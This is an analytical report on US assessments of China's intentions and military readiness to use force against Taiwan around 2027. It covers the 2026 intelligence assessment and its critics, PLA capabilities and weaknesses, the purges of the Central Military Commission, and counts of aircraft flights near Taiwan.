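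Beijing has also never publicly confirmed the readiness order. Yang reports that when reporters asked about the American intelligence assessment in March 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told US institutions to stop hyping the "China threat". Zhu Fenglian, a spokeswoman for the government's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that China sought peaceful unification but would "never promise to renounce the use of force". Neither reply settles whether Xi set a date for readiness.

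### The 2026 assessment and its critics

The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 contains the most direct official judgement of China's intentions. ODNI (2026), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. It expected Beijing to spend 2026 trying to create the conditions for unification short of conflict. It noted that China publicly treats unification as a requirement for "national rejuvenation" by 2049. It judged that any decision to use force would depend on factors including the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene.

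The intelligence agencies' judgement is narrower than some headlines suggested. The word "currently" allows for a change of plans. The judgement also covers only an invasion, so a blockade in 2027 would not contradict it. The Pentagon's 2025 report lists missile and air strikes and, possibly, a blockade as other ways China could use force.

Several news reports treated the assessment as a reversal. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026), a South China Morning Post article, said it appeared to walk back a Pentagon projection that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as 2027. But the Pentagon had written that China expected to be *able* to do so. Liang's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), a note for the Arms Control Association, more carefully said that the assessment contradicted a "widespread interpretation" of Burns's statement. The intelligence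 agencies had not abandoned the claim about ability. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told senators on the day the assessment came out that China was still developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

Critics attacked the assessment within days. Jim Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times that it was "blatantly wrong", because both Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had ordered the PLA to be able to take Taiwan by 2020. If Fanell is right about those orders, they weaken his argument, because 2020 passed without an invasion and an order to be ready by a certain year is therefore a poor guide to when China will attack.

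Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, had a better objection. He accepted that the assessment might reflect recent intelligence, but pointed out that the decision belongs to one isolated leader, who could conclude tomorrow that the war with Iran had left the United States distracted and short of munitions, and go ahead. Carl Schuster, a retired naval intelligence officer, agreed that China had no set date but feared that the wording would encourage Americans to relax. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) similarly argues that the agencies understated China's strategy towards Taiwan. These are warnings that intentions can change quickly, and they do not show that the agencies missed a Chinese plan for 2027.

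Some of the criticism concerned the politics of the official said to have drafted the passage, but those politics have no bearing on what Xi intends. A senior intelligence official replied that the assessment was the agencies' collective judgement and dismissed Burns's 2023 remarks as "old". It is unclear from this reply whether the agencies still believe Xi gave the order.

Officials who spoke to Reuters later in the year apparently did. In a report of 1 October, published as The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), two current US officials, a former one and another person familiar with the matter said that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They treated Xi's instruction as real, and officials said he had not rescinded the goal. They gave two main reasons for doubting an attack:

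- The anti-corruption campaign in the PLA has delayed its readiness.
- Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will bring in a friendlier government.

The election offers only temporary reassurance, because Beijing loses its reason to wait if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term. The sources thought the danger would rise in that case, especially if President Lai Ching-te won again, and one official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty". They disagreed about whether Beijing would also wait for the US presidential election that year. All four spoke anonymously and the Pentagon declined to comment, so their view carries less weight than a published assessment. It does, however, match Burns's expectation that the risk would grow later in the decade.

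### Ready by 2027, with no plan for 2027

"Ready by 2027" and "no plan for 2027" can both be true, because the first is a deadline for having a capability and the second is a judgement about whether leaders have decided to use it that year. Armies often work towards a capability without a decision to use it.

The US Army, for example, has a readiness date of 2027 but no plan to start a war then. General Ronald Clark, who commands its forces in the Pacific, said on 27 October 2026 that the Davidson window was still relevant to his command. He was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that Clark treats the year as a deadline for American preparedness, not a forecast of war. His command has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies through the island chains of the western Pacific, and intends to continue after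 2027. American preparations for 2027 are therefore not independent evidence that China will attack then.

A ready military would be useful to Xi even if he had set no date for an invasion. It could frighten Taiwan's leaders into negotiating, deter a declaration of independence, or give him an option in an unforeseen crisis. An order to be ready is still a cause for concern, because a leader with no interest in using force would have little reason to single out Taiwan, and because once the ships, missiles and trained crews exist, deciding to use them takes much less time than preparing them took.

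Admiral Samuel Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, said in California on 5 December 2026 that he has always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date", since American forces must be ready every day (Altman, 2026, *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). He said the PLA had always been ready for what it might call a war of necessity, and its goal was to be ready for a war of choice. By a war of necessity he presumably meant one that Beijing feels forced into, for example by a declaration of independence, and by a war of choice one that it starts at a time that suits it.

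Paparo also said that China's confidence was increasing, while one of the officials in the Reuters report had suggested that Chinese commanders were dissatisfied with their readiness. Both may be right, because confidence can rise from a low level. Paparo expected any Chinese declaration of readiness to attack Taiwan to be "more or less a political declaration", which would make it a poor measure of what the PLA can do.

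## Assessments of how ready the PLA is

If a Chinese declaration of readiness would be mostly political, as Paparo expects, outsiders have to judge the PLA by other evidence. The main published assessments agree that the PLA has improved greatly but would still have problems in a major war. They disagree about how much those problems matter, partly because they cover different subjects.

### How the assessments are made

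The Pentagon published its latest China report on 23 December 2025 and has apparently not yet issued a 2026 edition. The report is a declassified summary, so it omits most of the intelligence behind its conclusions. Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, points out in *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) that much of the data stops in late 2024 or early 2025. He adds that this edition is the shortest since 2015 and contains almost nothing on the growth of the Chinese fleet.

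*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. "Peace disease" is a Chinese term for what decades without a major war do to an army. Xi has used it, and *PLA Daily* has used it repeatedly since 2018, according to *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋* (吳賜山, 2026).

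Interviews can reveal how Chinese crews behave, which is hard to see from a satellite. But these operators encountered the PLA in peacetime, and most of them are anonymous. Jones and colleagues also set out to examine weaknesses because they thought other studies dwelt too much on strengths, so their list is useful but was not meant as a balanced assessment.

Timothy Heath of RAND, an American research organization, bases his assessment mainly on politics and history. He asks what the PLA is for and whether an army with that purpose would fight well.

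### The Pentagon's case for progress

The U.S. Department of Defense judges that the PLA "continues to make steady progress toward its 2027 goals". Much of the department's evidence concerns China's ability to find and hit American forces far from the Chinese coast.

In January 2024 China had more than 359 satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, over three times as many as in 2018. The Pentagon also writes that China launched 67 such satellites during 2024 and ended the year with more than 500. Adding 67 to 359 gives only 426, so the two totals probably count different things, but both show rapid growth. The satellites help the PLA locate aircraft carriers and aim long-range missiles at them. The Pentagon thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, and that enough of them could seriously challenge American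 involvement.

The nuclear buildup serves the same purpose. China had a little over 600 warheads through 2024. Production had slowed, but the Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The PLA has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, and in December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which is practice for firing back before incoming warheads land. China's warning satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

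CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports that a Washington consultancy found China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does.

This evidence shows what China has bought and built, which is the easiest part of readiness to count. Later in its report, the Pentagon is more cautious. It says that as of 2024 China's leaders probably saw the PLA's capabilities for a Taiwan campaign as improving, but remained unsure that it could seize the island while holding off the United States. Gabbard gave the Senate a similar assessment in March 2026.

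Erickson writes that Beijing denounces the report and accuses the Pentagon of exaggerating China's capabilities, without substantiating the charge. China could answer the warhead estimate by publishing its own number, but it does not. Erickson also criticizes commentators who treat a single new Chinese missile as insurmountable.

### Four ways to use force against Taiwan

The U.S. Department of Defense describes four options that Beijing is probably considering. Beijing could combine them or move from one to the next.

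| Option | What the PLA would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion short of war | Combine cyberattacks, electronic attacks and limited strikes with economic and diplomatic pressure | Success depends on Taiwan's will to resist and on outside support; may decide nothing |
| Missile and air strikes | Hit air bases, radars, communications and leaders | The services would struggle to coordinate, and to assess damage fast enough to order a second strike |
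| Blockade | Cut off sea and air traffic for weeks or months, with missile strikes and perhaps the seizure of outlying islands | The Pentagon names no weakness specific to a blockade, but Taiwan would still have to give in |
| Landing | Break through the shore defences, hold a beachhead and build up forces to take key territory | Needs control of the air and sea, and more transport than the PLA has |

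The Pentagon expects problems with cyber operations in all four cases, because the PLA has not used them in combat and is still adjusting to the 2024 reorganization of its information forces.

The first three options work only if Taiwan's government decides to yield, a weakness that has little to do with the PLA's skill. A landing is the most decisive option but also the hardest. The Pentagon says that the PLA almost certainly lacks the conventional air and sea transport for a large-scale assault and sees no sign that the navy is adding many landing ships.

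Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led US forces in the Pacific, made this shortage central to his argument in *Foreign Affairs* that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, replies that Blair counted only the navy's own ships. The PLA has modified civilian car ferries so that amphibious armoured vehicles can drive off them into the water and swim ashore. It has also built self-propelled bridges for unloading later waves of vehicles where there is no working port. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judges that China is probably getting better at mobilizing civilian resources for military use.

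Shugart is right that a count of naval landing ships understates what the PLA could carry, but the drills do not show how many ferries would survive missiles and mines, or how well civilian crews would perform under fire. Shugart himself thinks success would be far from assured, especially against the United States. His main point is that doubting China would succeed is not the same as being confident it would fail.

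### Weaknesses in how the PLA fights

Jones and colleagues and the Pentagon used different evidence but agree that moving targets are a problem for the PLA. Planners can choose the weapon and aiming point for an airfield years ahead. But a missile truck on Taiwan may fire and drive off within minutes, and an American carrier has to be tracked continuously because it will move while a missile is in flight. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have serious difficulty quickly identifying, attacking and assessing targets it has not planned for. In *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, Ma (2026) reports that interviewees thought the air force was far better at hitting stationary targets than mobile ones. PLA units have tried to buy software that fuses sensor data and assesses damage, which is aimed at much the same problem.

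Jones and colleagues also see a risk that a unit's commander and its political commissar, who share command, will disagree or hesitate in combat. Party leaders regard the arrangement as a strength because it reinforces their control. The historical evidence is mixed. The PLA had commissars both when it fought American-led forces to a stalemate in Korea and when it performed rather poorly against Vietnam in 1979. A modern joint operation requires faster decisions than either war did, so the Korean precedent is only mildly reassuring for Beijing.

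The PLA has had standing joint commands for about a decade, which should help its services fight together. But Jones and colleagues expect joint operations to be difficult in a major war, because habits and culture change more slowly than command structures.

Jones and colleagues also describe weaknesses in logistics and in submarine and anti-submarine warfare, and the second matters much more for Taiwan. The PLA has few overseas bases and limited long-range transport, so it would struggle to sustain operations beyond the first island chain, the line of islands that runs south from Japan. Taiwan is part of that chain, where they regard the PLA as a particularly serious threat. The logistics shortage would therefore hurt China much more in the Indian Ocean than in the Taiwan Strait. They call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel". American submarines could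 attack an invasion fleet in the strait itself, although the Chinese navy is working on this weakness.

Training should make up for some of the PLA's missing combat experience, but Ma writes that exercises are often scripted, predictable or too easy, and that some of the harshest criticism comes from inside China. One Chinese scholar complained of too little "smell of gunpowder", and Chinese studies have called heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style". Pilots have reason to avoid risks where one mistake can end a career.

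Corruption makes the PLA's readiness harder to measure. Jones and colleagues write that it may lead to falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and false proficiency reports. According to the Pentagon, He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the CMC, complained to military delegates in March 2024 about false reports to the leadership. If such reports are common, Xi may not know how ready his forces are.

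The PLA's readiness depends on how it would do against a particular opponent near China's coast, so its faults alone do not show that it would lose. Jones and colleagues stress that any military, including the American one, would face serious difficulties against another major power. The United States has more recent combat experience, but against insurgents and smaller states, and many of its ships and aircraft are decades old.

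### Heath's case against the PLA as a fighting force

Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, argues more broadly that the PLA is still focused on upholding party rule, not on preparing for war. He accepts that the PLA has an impressive arsenal and that Chinese forces frequently inflict heavy losses on American forces in simulated wars over Taiwan, but he argues that armies with advanced weapons sometimes fail to use them well. If he is right, reform will not easily remove the commissars and political controls, because they serve the PLA's main purpose.

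Heath had defended a related view at a USCC hearing in 2024, saying it would take months to rally China for war. Commissioners objected that moving to a war footing is a matter of degree and that China had been doing it for years. Heath agreed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. His concession is significant because a country already partly on a war footing would give less warning. China Leadership Monitor carries a similar argument to Heath's, that Chinese authorities treat Taiwan mainly as a political problem and the PLA mostly supports civilian-led efforts with actions short of war.

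Heath's premise is sound, since the PLA is openly a party army, but his conclusion follows less easily. When the CMC revised the PLA's basic regulations in February 2025, it gave combat effectiveness a higher priority and also stressed political loyalty, so the leadership evidently thinks it can have both. And if party leaders decided that their rule depended on taking Taiwan, an army devoted to party rule would have good reason to prepare for that war. Heath's argument is better evidence of how the PLA might perform than of whether Xi would use it.

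### The purges

Only two of the seven members who began the CMC's current term in October 2022 are still active. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his seat in October 2023. Miao Hua, who oversaw political work and promotions, was under investigation by November 2024, and He Weidong, a vice chairman, disappeared from public view in March 2025. CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Beijing announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

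On 28 August 2026 the legislature's standing committee removed Zhang and Liu from the state CMC, leaving only Xi and one general, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party has not publicly removed them from its own CMC, which holds the real power, but the two commissions function as a single body. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the party promoted the remaining general to the Politburo in October.

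The removals reach well below the CMC. Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, cites a February CSIS estimate that Xi had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. Li also notes that Zhang and Liu were among the few serving generals with battlefield experience, Zhang from the 1979 war and Liu from border fighting in the 1980s. Neither conflict involved drones or satellite targeting, so losing their authority may hurt the PLA more than losing their tactical knowledge.

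The Pentagon expects short-term disruption but thinks the PLA could emerge as a better force. This is plausible because corrupt procurement contributed to faulty lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier. Erickson notes that, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report, the investigation probably led the PLA to repair the silos, which would have made the missiles more ready. Promotion decisions may also improve, since Miao possibly recommended officers in exchange for bribes, and officers who pay for their posts are not necessarily competent.

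Yet an honest replacement may also lack the necessary skills. Jones and colleagues find it unclear whether Xi is choosing capable commanders or merely loyal ones. According to Ma's summary, they also find that the purges have left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on the centre. In 2023, for example, Xi gave the top posts in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, to officers from the navy and air force. The Pentagon attributes this choice to a preference for loyal outsiders. Such officers have to learn a complicated force while commanding it, and one of them later lost his post too. The Pentagon also casts doubt on its own hopeful scenario by noting that earlier campaigns failed to end corruption, probably because the party would not change the practices that feed it or allow independent investigators.

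A silo lid can be fixed in months, but training a senior commander takes many years. The harm from the purges is therefore likely to come before August 2027, and many of the benefits after it. This is consistent with the officials who told Reuters in October 2026 that the campaign had delayed readiness.

Erickson argues that disruption and progress coexist, and he warns against letting the purges obscure the modernization. He published this on 9 January 2026, before Beijing announced the investigations of Zhang and Liu, so the disruption is now larger than he described. He is probably still right about the equipment, because shipyards and missile factories can keep delivering while the CMC is almost empty. That reasoning does not extend to planning and commanding a war over Taiwan, which the missing generals would have led.

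### What the flight counts measure

Press reports often treat the number of Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan as a sign of approaching war. The usual figure covers aircraft that enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area extending well beyond its sovereign airspace in which Taiwan monitors and identifies aircraft. In one report, the U.S. Department of Defense gives 972 for 2021, 1,733 for 2022, 1,703 for 2023 and about 2,771 for 2024 up to late November. Elsewhere in the report, it uses Taiwanese data to put the whole of 2024 at 3,067. By either count, the number roughly tripled from 2021 to 2024.

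The flights put pressure on Taiwan, whose forces have to watch each one and decide how to respond, and they give Chinese crews practice in the airspace where they might have to fight. The PLA has also made its presence so routine that it can quickly add forces with little preparation, which could shorten the warning before an attack.

Political events also affect the counts. On one day in October 2024, after a speech by President Lai, about 153 aircraft entered the zone as part of the Joint Sword-2024B exercise. That day accounts for more than 5 percent of the Pentagon's count for the year. The total also fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, but this does not show that the PLA became less capable.

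These counts include repeat flights into the zone by the same aircraft, and they don't measure the PLA's ability to do what an invasion would require, such as clearing mines, carrying tanks across the strait, landing troops under fire and keeping them supplied for weeks. Exercises provide more evidence because they rehearse parts of a blockade and a strike campaign, though without enemy fire. In Joint Sword-2024B, the PLA placed a carrier group east of Taiwan and simulated a blockade of key ports while the coast guard circled the island. In another exercise in December 2025, it displayed long-range rocket artillery.
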